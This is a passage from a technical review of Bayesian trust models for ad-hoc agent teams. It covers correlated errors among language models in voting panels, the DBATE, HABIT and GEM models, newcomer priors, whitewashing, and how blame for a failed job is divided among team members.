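Nguyen defines trust in a group by the quality of the joint output it will deliver in a given situation. The thesis focuses on ad-hoc groups, which form for one task and soon disband, so a group's own record is often short or out of date.

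### When failures share a cause

Independence is a strong assumption for agents that work on the same job. Suppose instead that each job has a hidden condition that affects all three members. The condition is good with probability 0.9, and each member then succeeds with probability 0.98. Otherwise it is bad, perhaps because the request is ambiguous or a service they all use is down, and each succeeds with probability 0.18. In the network, all arrows point downwards:

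```
              condition
            /     |     \
   retriever   analyst   checker
            \     |     /
            team outcome
```

Each member still succeeds 90% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.9. The joint figures change, however.

| What the client counts as success | Independent members | Shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| One member picked at random succeeds | 0.90 | 0.90 |
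| All three succeed | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| At least two succeed | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| The retriever succeeds, and so does the analyst or the checker | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A shared cause bunches the failures into fewer jobs. That helps a team whose members must all succeed, because a job with three failures is no worse for the client than a job with one. It hurts a team that relies on voting, because the other members tend to fail when the client needs them to outvote a mistake. In the last row the two effects almost cancel out. The client that lost 28 per job with independent members would gain 19 per job under the second row's shared condition, although each member's record is the same.

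Assuming that members fail independently greatly overstates the benefit of redundancy. A single member fails on 10% of jobs. Majority voting among three members cuts this to 2.8% if they are independent but only to 9.3% with the shared condition, and about 99% of those failures happen when the condition is bad. Adding members doesn't help, because a larger panel is more likely to be right in the good condition but also more likely to be wrong in the bad one. The majority fails on 9.6% of jobs with five members and on 10% with a very large panel. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general theorem that, as a panel grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the probability of a condition in which each vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

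A common shorthand is the effective number of independent voters,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. In the example ρ is 0.64, so three members are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 1/0.64, or 1.6. The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies from job to job. It doesn't give the majority's accuracy, which also depends on how the shared condition works.

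The client cannot detect the shared condition from the members' separate records. If it knows only that each member succeeds 90% of the time, the probability that all three succeed could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, and the probability that at least two succeed could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1. To narrow these ranges, the client has to grade the members on the same jobs and count how often they fail together. Any two members would both fail on about 1% of jobs if their failures were independent, and on 6.8% with the shared condition, so a hundred jobs would usually distinguish the two cases.

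The client can also use the network during a job. If the client sees that the analyst has failed, the probability of a bad condition rises from 0.10 to 0.82, and the trust value for the checker on that job falls from 0.90 to 0.32. If the model assumed that members were independent, the checker's trust value would stay at 0.90, and the client would rely on a checker that would probably fail too.

### Correlated errors among language models

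Correlated failures were a problem in software engineering long before language models. John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986 on an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same missile-defence specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected under independence. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs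 failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting mostly helped because it protected against picking that program. Another 27 programs never failed, so a client that could recognise one of them would not need to vote.

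Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They model each agent as having a hidden score for each item, part of which it shares with the other agents, and as approving the item if the score is below a cut-off. The correlation between these scores was almost 1 when the same model voted repeatedly, so polling one model three times brought almost no benefit. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families.

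To compare this with the example, take two agents that each fail on 10% of jobs. With a score correlation of 0.6, they would fail together on about 3.9% of jobs, roughly halfway between the 1% for independent agents and the 6.8% for the shared condition. A majority of three would fail on 7.3%. For an unlimited panel, Li and Hai give the limit

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is one agent's accuracy, ρ is here the correlation between scores, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6 the limit is 4.9%, so an unlimited panel of such agents would still fail more often than three independent ones.

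By this calculation, three agents get about 37% of the improvement they would get if their failures were independent. Measurements on real code are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and simulated voting among the solutions. Groups of three got 43% of the improvement expected under independence, and groups of five got 44%. When every solution came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. Voting among five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91.

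Other tasks give higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The trading signals in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) had a correlation of 0.96. The majority of three calls was right 59.9% of the time, which is practically no better than a single call, whereas three independent calls would have reached 64.9%.

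*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to make one model's attempts in a mathematics competition more independent by prompting each with a different strategy, such as working backwards, and concluded that this does not work. Even a correlation of 0.3 between attempts reduces eight of them to the equivalent of 2.6 independent ones.

When models fail on the same question but give different wrong answers, a correct minority may still win the vote. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company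 agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing a panel's members with more accurate models may therefore reduce its errors but make the remaining ones more similar.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weak members can also lower a panel's score, but fifteen independent voters would reach 95% even if each were right only 70% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. That figure is not useful as a trust value, since a client that could tell which model was right would not need the others.

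Correlated errors also matter for the client's checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The overrating was often worse for models from the judge's own company. A client that wants its checker to catch the analyst's mistakes should therefore measure how often it catches them, rather than rely on the checker's accuracy alone.

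### Choosing and testing the rule

The network's last arrows, from the members to the team outcome, also need a rule. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) uses an AND rule for a team of agents that builds insurance-pricing models. The whole workflow succeeds with probability 0.99 if the model, its review and its explanation are all sound, and 0.01 otherwise. The inputs come from the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words, after a conversion based on test runs. In the paper's example, most steps have a value of about 0.8, but the whole workflow has only 0.55.

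An AND rule should produce this kind of drop, but the trust values were not a good guide to quality. With Llama 3.1 as the underlying model, the average workflow value was 0.55, although nine runs in ten succeeded. Llama 2 had the highest average, 0.73, but found only 45% of the errors the researchers had planted in the data. Qwen2.5 found 90% and had an average of 0.60. A client that picked the team with the highest trust value would have picked the one that found the fewest planted errors. Ten ordinary runs per model is a small sample, though the gap in error detection is large. The network also leaves out repeated attempts. If the reviewer sends work back, only the final version counts as evidence, so the network cannot be used to estimate whether three rounds of repairs are a good or bad sign.

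Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, tested an even stricter rule on a planner, an evaluator and a generator that answer questions from retrieved documents. If any of the three fails, the network treats the whole answer as a failure. On the harder of two benchmarks, the predicted failure probabilities differed from the observed rates by 11 to 14 percentage points on average. On the easier one, they differed by 48 to 49 points because the network predicted far too many failures. There, warnings from the planner and evaluator were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but a warning from either could still make the network predict failure for a correct answer. An AND rule like this is accurate only if a failure at any one stage makes the final answer wrong.

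When agents vote, something has to count the votes, and it can fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this in their network. If v is the probability that the voting program fails and F the probability that too many agents fail, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)F.

In the shared-condition example, F is 0.0925. A voting program that fails on 1% of jobs raises the total failure rate to 10.2%, which would make the panel less reliable than a single member.

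Tunctürk and colleagues represent shared causes with a "beta factor", a standard tool in safety engineering. It attributes a fraction of the strongest agent's failures to a cause that makes every agent fail at once, and treats the remaining failures as independent. If three agents each fail on 10% of jobs and the fraction is one half, a majority fails on 5.8% of jobs. The method is weaker when the agents are unequal, because shared failures can never be more common than the strongest agent's own failures. It therefore cannot represent two weak agents that regularly fail together and outvote a strong one.

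The test system had this mix of agents. Three models read hazard warnings from the European Chemicals Agency's pages on nine substances, ten times each. On substances with several warnings, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 7 of 69 runs and a small Qwen model failed on 30 of 70. From these results, the network estimated a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% for the panel and 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone. Voting corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. The exception came when a server error left only two models, one of which missed a warning. Voting protected well against choosing the wrong model but had no clear advantage over the best one. Nine substances are too few to support stronger conclusions, and when the researchers counted each substance once instead of ten times, the ranges for the panel and the best model overlapped.

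If approving a bad report does much more harm than rejecting a good one, a client with several checkers might require all of them to approve, rather than just a majority. When Li and Hai chose thresholds according to the harm from each kind of error, assuming independent votes, the average loss fell from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale. Adding the measured correlations reduced it to 50.8. The correlations were more useful for predicting a committee's performance. With them, the model explained 97% of the variation in losses on new items, compared with 84% without.

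Shared blind spots can make unanimous approval weaker evidence of quality than a split vote. Suppose half of all reports are good, and each of five checkers independently approves a good report with probability 0.8. One bad report in five has a flaw that none of the checkers can see, so they all approve it. They each independently approve the other bad reports with probability 0.1. A report that four of the five checkers approve is good with probability 0.999, but one that all five approve is good with probability only 0.62.

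### DBATE: one hidden state for the group

All these networks describe a single job. Nguyen and Bai (2018), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network approach for agent group trust evaluation*, instead follow a group over time with a model called DBATE, which Nguyen had described in detail in the thesis. DBATE gives the whole group one hidden state, much like the shared condition above, and has no nodes for individual members. It infers that state from the circumstances of each job. The calculation has five steps.

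1. *Choose the states.* In the experiments a group is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and it can switch between jobs.
2. *Record the observations.* For each past job, the truster notes the rating, the number of tasks the group was handling at once, and who its members were.
3. *Select the features.* The truster keeps those that tell it most about the outcome and drops those that largely duplicate another.
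4. *Run one filter per feature.* It trains a separate hidden Markov model on each feature with the Baum-Welch algorithm, then filters the record to estimate the group's current state and predict the next outcome.
5. *Average the results.* The truster sets the lowest outcome it would accept. Each filter gives a probability of reaching it, and the trust value is the plain average of these probabilities.

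The third step uses information gain, the amount by which knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose the client's team succeeds on 80% of jobs, so the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The team is busy half the time, and it succeeds on 60% of jobs when busy and on all of them when it has nothing else to do. Knowing whether the team is busy lowers the average uncertainty to 0.49 bits, a gain of about 0.24. If overwork makes all the members fail together, recording the workload also lets the client see part of the hidden condition before hiring the team.

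The average in the last step is not a joint posterior, the probability of success given all the features at once. Suppose for simplicity that a trustworthy group always succeeds and an untrustworthy one always fails, and that both are equally likely at first. The ratings alone give a probability of 0.8 that the group is trustworthy, and so does the workload alone. DBATE's answer is 0.8. But if the two features are independent given the state, Bayes' rule gives

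(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

Adding a third feature with no information, at 0.5, would lower DBATE's answer to 0.7 but leave the joint posterior at 0.94. If the workload merely repeated what was already in the ratings, the average of 0.8 would be correct, and multiplying would count the same evidence twice. But the thesis introduces DBATE with a graph in which one state produces all the observations, so a single filter should use them together.

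The published prediction formula also multiplies the probability of each state by a transition probability between states, when it should use the probability of each outcome in that state. These are interchangeable only if each state corresponds to exactly one outcome. The error is easy to overlook in the experiments, which have two states and two outcomes, but a client with five grades of report would need a separate table of outcome probabilities.

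Nguyen tested DBATE in a simulated market with 500 consumers and 60 providers. Each provider offered one of ten simple services, and providers formed groups to deliver combinations of them. Nguyen compared DBATE with a hidden Markov model that used only ratings, adapted from Moe and colleagues, and with Wang and Singh's evidence-based trust, which uses counts of good and bad outcomes. Nguyen measured accuracy by the false-positive rate, the share of failed jobs that a method had predicted would succeed.

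| Group | Jobs so far | Evidence-based trust | Hidden Markov model | DBATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed members | 100 | 1.000 | 0.272 | 0.265 |
| Fixed members | 150 | 1.000 | 0.163 | 0.183 |
| Changing members | 200 | 0.282 | 0.469 | 0.437 |
| Changing members, intensive training | 20 | 0.486 | 0.785 | 0.692 |
| Changing members, intensive training | 200 | 0.282 | 0.316 | 0.219 |

DBATE was meant for groups with changing members, but there it did much worse than evidence-based trust until Nguyen increased the number of training rounds. Intensive training also improved the ordinary hidden Markov model, from 0.469 to 0.316, so much of DBATE's final result comes from training that would also help simpler models. DBATE's lead over the hidden Markov model grew from 0.03 to 0.10, which suggests that its extra features contain useful information. With fixed members, the two models were practically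 equal. The hidden Markov model led by at most three jobs after 150 jobs, but this contradicts the thesis's statement that DBATE is more accurate for such groups.

After 20 jobs, DBATE missed 69% of failures even with intensive training, while evidence-based trust missed 49%. Ad-hoc groups often disband before completing 20 jobs together, so this result is probably the most relevant to the groups the thesis is about. Nguyen acknowledges that DBATE is unsuitable when a system is new and has little data.

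A client also needs to know each method's false-negative rate, the share of successful jobs that the method had predicted would fail, but the thesis does not report it. DBATE's false-positive rate of 0.219 could therefore reflect more accurate predictions or just more frequent predictions of failure. A method that always predicted failure would have a false-positive rate of 0, but a client who followed it would never hire a group. The rate of 1.000 for evidence-based trust is hard to interpret too. It means that the method predicted success before every failure, as any method would if the group's average stayed above the cut-off for predicting success. The thesis also does not check whether groups with a trust value of 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time, and without that check the client cannot safely compare the value with its break-even point.

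DBATE did respond sensibly to workload. Its trust values fell as a group took on more tasks at once and could recover while the group was idle, whereas the other two methods hardly reacted. A client could use this to decide whether and when to hire a team. But the relationship between workload and performance was built into the simulation, and Nguyen did not test the model on records from a real market, where good teams may be busier because they attract more work.

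The model also assumes that all feedback is accurate and that the probabilities inside each filter stay fixed. The first assumption excludes dishonest reporters. The second fits poorly with groups whose members change, because a new analyst can change how often the team succeeds in either state. If each combination of members counts as a separate observation, a new combination has no history, and the client must again combine what it knows about the individual members.

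## Passing evidence between a group and its members

When a team replaces its analyst, the client often has no record of the new analyst's work. If the client graded only the team's finished reports, it may also know little about the existing members. It can estimate the new analyst's reliability from the records of similar analysts, and the existing members' reliability from the team's results.

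### What a group's record implies about a newcomer

A client can judge a new agent using evidence about a group of agents that do the same kind of work, such as all the analysts that one company supplies. In a hierarchical model, each analyst has its own reliability, drawn from a distribution that describes the company. The client learns that distribution from the analysts it has already worked with, then uses it as the prior for the next analyst's reliability.

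| Prior for the newcomer | Before any job | After 1 failure | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Analysts at the first three companies have the same average reliability, but individual reliability varies more at some companies than at others. With Beta(80, 20), nearly all analysts have a reliability close to 0.8, so three failures by the newcomer are probably bad luck. With Beta(0.8, 0.2), most analysts either almost always succeed or almost always fail, so a single failure suggests that the newcomer is one of those who almost always fail.

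To find a and b, the client looks for values that make its existing records probable. If analyst j has s successes and f failures, the probability of that record is

B(a + s, b + f) / B(a, b),

where B is the Beta function, which scales a Beta curve so that its area is one. The client multiplies these probabilities over all the analysts it has used. It takes a lot of analysts to pin down a and b. Suppose the client has graded 20 jobs by each. The observed success rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the Beta(8, 2) company and 0.10 in the Beta(80, 20) company. If all the analysts were identical, luck alone would still produce 0.09. A client that has used only a few analysts should therefore average over many plausible values of a and b, rather than rely on the best-fitting pair.

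Using the combined record of the company's analysts as a prior for the newcomer treats them all as one agent. If the analysts have 800 successes and 200 failures between them, the prior would be Beta(800, 200), and three failures by the newcomer would still leave the trust value at 0.80. The combined record gives a very precise estimate of the average success rate, but it doesn't measure how far an individual may differ from that average.

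### HABIT: learning from groups and reports together

HABIT, a two-level hierarchical model by Teacy and colleagues, applies the same idea to reports as well as to the client's own records.

- The lower level has a "confidence model" for every pair of observer and trustee, which describes the outcomes that this observer gets from this trustee. For successes and failures it can be a Beta distribution, and for delivery times a normal distribution.
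- The upper level, the "reputation model", makes a list for each trustee of its reliability as each observer experiences it. It treats every trustee's list as an independent draw from one shared distribution, whose parameters are called φ.

φ therefore covers both how trustees usually behave and how one observer's experience relates to another's. If the analysts that a reporter rates at 0.2 usually succeed nine times in ten for the client, the client can learn this and use it. Observers don't even have to measure the same thing. A client can also treat its own finance jobs as if another observer had reported them, and so learn how well they predict medical ones.

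An exact calculation is usually impossible, so HABIT estimates the client's expected utility by sampling.

1. For every observer and trustee with a record, except the client's own record of the new analyst, draw a possible reliability from the posterior for that record.
2. Draw a possible φ, given all these reliabilities.
3. Draw a reliability for the new analyst in its work for the client, given φ, the values drawn for the reporters' experience of it, and any outcomes the client has seen itself.
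4. Draw an outcome from that reliability and note its utility.
5. Repeat the first four steps and average the utilities.

Teacy and colleagues expect 30 to 100 independent samples to be enough for most purposes.

The first step is weak because it draws each reliability from that pair's record alone, so the group's record does not improve the estimates for its existing members. Suppose the client has hired 20 analysts from a company once each, and all 20 jobs succeeded. With a flat prior on the company's average, the next analyst's first job should have a trust value of 21/22, or 0.95. If every analyst starts from a flat prior, HABIT would give a value of at most about 0.67, because a single success only raises each analyst's own estimate to 0.67. The error shrinks as the individual records get longer, but a hierarchical model should help most in large groups whose members have short records.

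#### The Dirichlet-process version

Teacy and colleagues built two versions of the upper level. One uses a Dirichlet process, which assumes that a new trustee either behaves exactly like one the client already knows or behaves in a new way. After n trustees, the probability of new behaviour is c₀/(c₀ + n), where c₀ is a constant that the modeller chooses. The trust value is then a weighted average that the client can compute exactly, without sampling.

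Suppose the client has used five analysts for 20 jobs each. Four succeeded 18 times, and the fifth succeeded twice. With c₀ = 1 and flat priors, a newcomer starts with a trust value of 0.68. Each outcome shifts weight towards the earlier analysts that the newcomer resembles. One failure lowers the trust value to 0.38, and a second to 0.21.

Reports work the same way. Suppose a reporter rated 18 of 20 jobs "bad" for each of the four good analysts and 18 of 20 "good" for the poor one. It now rates nine of a newcomer's ten jobs "good". These ratings resemble those it gave the poor analyst, so the newcomer's trust value is 0.22. Like BLADE, HABIT can use ratings from a reporter that consistently reverses them.

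The method depends on the client being somewhat uncertain about the earlier trustees. If every record covered thousands of jobs, reported success rates of 0.88 and 0.92 would no longer match, and the client would learn almost nothing about one analyst from the other. A client that knows a few analysts very well would then use its flat prior for most newcomers.

#### The Gaussian version

The other version avoids this problem by assuming the lists of reliabilities follow a multivariate normal distribution. The mean describes the typical trustee, and the covariances describe how closely each reporter's experience tracks the client's. Evidence about one trustee now informs estimates for others with similar, not just identical, reported rates. However, this version needs sampling and can represent only linear relationships. A normal distribution also gives some probability to reliabilities above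 one or below zero, though Teacy and colleagues argue that this causes few problems in practice.

### How well HABIT predicts

In simulations, Teacy and colleagues compared the Dirichlet-process version, two Gaussian versions and BLADE with a truster that ignored all evidence. One Gaussian version started with no assumptions about reporters, and the other with a sceptical prior, under which reports contain no information. After studying other trustees in the same group, each truster had to predict its expected utility from a trustee it had never dealt with.

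When there were no reports, all three versions of HABIT did at least as well as the truster that ignored the evidence, and they did better when the group's members were similar. BLADE gained nothing, because it does not use other trustees' behaviour as evidence about a new one.

With an honest and accurate reporter, every version of HABIT did at least as well as BLADE, with as little as half the error. Teacy and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the models compare. BLADE relates individual outcomes to individual ratings, but the client and the reporter never see the same job. If an analyst succeeds half the time for everyone, BLADE cannot distinguish its record from noise. HABIT compares success rates, so an accurate report that an analyst is erratic is as useful as an accurate report that another is dependable.

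When half of the reported outcomes were random, HABIT still learned from the reports, but BLADE did no better than it would have without them. When all of the reported outcomes were random and there were few known trustees, the Gaussian version with no prior assumptions inferred correlations that did not exist, and its predictions were worse than they would have been without the reports. It had 7 direct observations of each known trustee and 148 reported outcomes for the new one. The sceptical version avoided this error but learned more slowly from good reporters. A client that expects many bad reporters should probably still use the sceptical version.

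None of these experiments gave the truster any outcomes from the new trustee itself, so they test the value at which a newcomer should start but not how far that value should fall after, for example, three failures. Teacy and colleagues left this out because HABIT and BLADE treat direct experience the same way when it is their only evidence. But the models can still differ in how they combine direct experience with group evidence, and combining the two is the main purpose of a hierarchical prior.

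Teacy and colleagues also tested HABIT on real data, the response times of 50 news websites. Four computers contacted every site once a minute for three to four days. One computer at the University of Southampton acted as the truster. Two others on the same network and one on a rural connection in Ireland acted as reporters. HABIT had to predict the response time of a site the truster had never contacted.

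The other sites' response times made the predictions more accurate, and reports usually helped further. The Gaussian version needed at least five known sites before it could learn anything. With reports from the same network, its error was close to zero, mainly because each site's speed was stable and the Southampton computers recorded nearly the same times. The Dirichlet-process version did better with the Irish reports, but with the local ones it needed many more sites to match the Gaussian version. These results show that the method works on measurements that do not fit its assumptions perfectly, but they are weaker evidence about markets, because neither the websites nor the reporters had any reason to deceive the truster.

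### New identities and unfair starting points

A client that judges newcomers by their group also has some protection against whitewashing, in which an agent with a bad record comes back under a new name. In an early proposal, Zacharia and colleagues gave every newcomer the lowest possible rating. Nobody would then gain from a new name, but honest newcomers would start with the same rating as known cheats.

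HABIT instead learns how newcomers behave. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Trust Model based on Reputation and Group Behaviour*, Teacy, Jennings and colleagues proposed that the client can group agents by how long they have been in the system. The more newcomers turn out to be whitewashers, the lower the starting value for all newcomers. If honest newcomers succeed 90% of the time and whitewashers 20%, a newcomer starts at 0.83 when one in ten is a whitewasher, and at 0.55 when half are.

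This reduces whitewashing but does not eliminate it, because a new name helps any agent whose trust value is below the starting value for newcomers. With a starting value of 0.83, that includes many mediocre agents as well as cheats. With a starting value of 0.55, the client that breaks even at 0.6 hires no newcomers, so the honest half cannot build a record.

A trial job can get around this problem. If a good draft gains 80 and a bad one loses 120, hiring a newcomer with a trust value of 0.55 loses 10 on average. But a success raises the trust value to 0.77, and a second job at that value has an expected gain of about 35. Since the trial succeeds 55% of the time, the prospect of one more job is worth about 19, which is more than the expected loss of 10. This assumes that cheats fail at a steady rate, whereas a cheat that understood the method would do the trial job well and cheat on the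 next.

The same problem affects any good agent from a poor group. Suppose an analyst has a reliability of 0.9, but its company's record implies a prior of Beta(4, 6), so its estimated reliability starts at 0.40. It would need about 7 jobs to raise the estimate to 0.6, or about 67 if the prior were Beta(40, 60). A client that never hires below 0.6 would not give it any jobs. A client can therefore underestimate a group indefinitely, whereas one that overestimates a group tends to correct the mistake after hiring its members and seeing them fail.

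Visible features, such as a qualification or membership of an organisation, can also define a group. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) have each agent learn "stereotypes" that link its partners' features to how they behaved, and apply them to unknown partners. Agents can share their stereotypes with others and use them to look for unwanted bias in the reports they receive, as when a reporter marks down everyone from one organisation regardless of their work.

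In an earlier version, which Teacy and colleagues review, the truster uses regression to predict a trust value from a set of yes-or-no features. The regression can discover which features matter, while HABIT needs someone to define the groups first. Teacy and colleagues object that it gives an agent seen once the same influence as one seen a hundred times, so a few lucky or unlucky jobs can create a stereotype. They also object that its method for combining the stereotype with the newcomer's own record is designed only for the Beta reputation system. A hierarchical prior addresses both problems, since a and b determine how many jobs it takes to outweigh the group. If the trustees are people, though, the client may have no right to use a feature such as nationality, even if it improves the predictions.

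### Dividing the blame for a failed job

Now suppose the client sees only the team's results. For simplicity, this example omits the checker and assumes that a report is acceptable only if both the retriever and the analyst do their work correctly. The retriever does so with probability 0.95 and the analyst, independently, with probability 0.80, so the team fails on 24% of jobs.

| What the client knows | Chance that the retriever failed | Chance that the analyst failed |
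|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| The report was unacceptable | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| The report was unacceptable and the analyst failed | 0.05 | 1 |
| The report was unacceptable and the analyst succeeded | 1 | 0 |

The second row comes from Bayes' rule. A failure by either member always ruins the report, so given a bad report, the probability that the retriever failed is 0.05/0.24 and the probability that the analyst failed is 0.20/0.24. These add up to more than one because both may have failed. Once the client learns that the analyst failed, that failure fully accounts for the bad report, and the retriever's probability of failure returns to 0.05. This effect is called explaining away. In the network, arrows run from both members to the team's outcome, so their failures are independent until the client sees that outcome and dependent afterwards.

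The client can now divide one failure between the two agents' records. It adds 0.21 of a failure and 0.79 of a success to the retriever's counts, and 0.83 of a failure and 0.17 of a success to the analyst's. If it previously held Beta(19, 1) for the retriever and Beta(8, 2) for the analyst, their trust values fall to 0.94 and 0.74.

Many systems simply give every member the group's rating. That would lower the retriever to 0.90 and the analyst to 0.73, which makes little difference after one job. But after many jobs both members would end up at the team's success rate of 0.76. This is nearly right for the analyst and badly wrong for the retriever, which another team might then turn down. (If a common cause makes both members fail together, part of the blame belongs to neither.)

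Hang and Singh use this kind of calculation in *Trustworthy Service Selection and Composition* for web services built from other services. In their example, a travel service relies on a hotel service and a car rental service, and the network has an arrow from each of these to the travel service. The client learns the probability that the travel service does well for each combination of results from the other two, so it doesn't have to assume that the travel service needs both to work.

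When the client cannot see how the hotel service performed, it estimates the missing result by expectation maximisation, the general method behind the Baum-Welch algorithm. It also uses a forgetting factor to give its old counts less weight.

### GEM: sharing out a group's rating

Nguyen and Quan Bai developed a different method, GEM. In three steps, it adjusts the group's rating for each member according to the ratings of that member's previous groups, without inferring who probably failed.

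1. *Evidential performance.* GEM averages the ratings of past groups in which the member worked with each of its present colleagues. Recent jobs and frequent partners count for more.
2. *Relevance.* GEM measures how similar the member's past groups are to the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. One minus the average similarity is the member's "unaccountability".
3. *The member's rating.* If the group's rating is lower than the member's evidential performance, the member's rating falls below that performance by the gap times its unaccountability. If the group's rating is higher, the member's rating rises by the gap times the relevance.

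In Nguyen's example, a member's past groups were rated 0.8, 0.75 and 0.9, with similarities of 1, 0.6 and 0.6. Its evidential performance is 0.81, its relevance 0.73 and its unaccountability 0.27. When the present group gets 0.5, the member's rating is

0.81 + 0.27 × (0.5 − 0.81) = 0.726.

A member with this history receives 27% of any drop but 73% of any rise. Suppose its groups are rated 0.5 and 1.0 equally often and its evidential performance stays at the average, 0.75. Its ratings would then be about 0.68 and 0.93, which average 0.81. The member's average rating would therefore be higher than its groups' average, without any evidence about its own work. If its relevance were below one half, the bias would be downward.

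A member with no history gets the group's rating unchanged, so for a new analyst in a failing team, GEM does no better than giving everyone the same rating.

Nguyen tested what the thesis calls satisfaction, assuming that members prefer higher ratings. While group ratings were falling, members' average reputation was 0.546 under GEM, 0.407 under an earlier method, and 0.380 under a method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Without data on each member's contribution, the Shapley method gave every member the group's rating. Nguyen counts GEM's higher average as a success, but the average does not measure accuracy. A method that gave every member a perfect rating would score even higher, but clients would learn nothing from its ratings.

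A separate test measured how consistent an agent's reputation was when its true quality was fixed. When 60% of requests were for group services, the reputation's variation was 0.07 with GEM and 0.16 in a system that left members of groups unrated. That system had no ratings for most jobs, so the result doesn't show that GEM is better than copying the group's rating. GEM's variation was also slightly lower than the 0.08 that both systems had when clients rated every agent directly. Direct ratings are better evidence about an agent, so low variation is probably not a good measure of accuracy.

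### When the members cannot be separated

Even if the client divides blame correctly, it cannot learn each member's reliability from the team's results alone. Suppose it sees 76 successes and 24 failures, and starts with the true values of 0.95 for the retriever and 0.80 for the analyst. Dividing the failures as above gives the retriever 95 successes in 100 and the analyst 80, which confirms those values. But a client that started with the two values swapped, or with both at 0.87, would also find its values confirmed, because any pair with a product of 0.76 fits the results equally well. More jobs of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the product but do not separate the two reliabilities. Without other evidence, the division of blame depends on the client's priors.

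This problem is worse when the conditional probability table must also be learned. In Hang and Singh's network, a client that never sees the constituent services has to estimate both their reliabilities and the table from a single success rate.

Changes in membership help, although they made it harder for DBATE to track a group. Suppose a second retriever has a reliability of 0.70, a second analyst has a reliability of 0.90, and the client observes three of the four possible teams.

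| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| First retriever | 0.76 | 0.855 |
| Second retriever | 0.56 | not yet tried |

With the same analyst, the first retriever's team succeeds with probability 0.76 and the second's with probability 0.56. If that ratio also holds for the second analyst, the untried team should succeed with probability 0.855 × 0.56/0.76, or 0.63, which is correct, so the client can choose the best team.

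The teams' success rates still don't show how good any one agent is. If both retrievers were slightly better and both analysts proportionally worse, each team's success rate would stay the same. The first retriever's own success rate could be anywhere from 0.855 to 1. This matters if the client wants to hire the retriever alone or decide which member to replace with an outside agent.

Teams of interchangeable agents settle the question. Suppose three agents, with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, can each do either job equally well. The client tries all three pairs and sees success rates of 0.76, 0.855 and 0.72. The first agent belongs to the first two pairs, so its reliability is

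√(0.76 × 0.855 / 0.72) = 0.95.

This estimate assumes that an agent is equally reliable with every partner, which may not be true of agents that have learned to work together. It also needs a lot of data. Its standard error is about 0.044 with 100 jobs for each pair, compared with about 0.022 from grading the agent's own work on 100 jobs. Matching the lower error would take about 1,250 team results.

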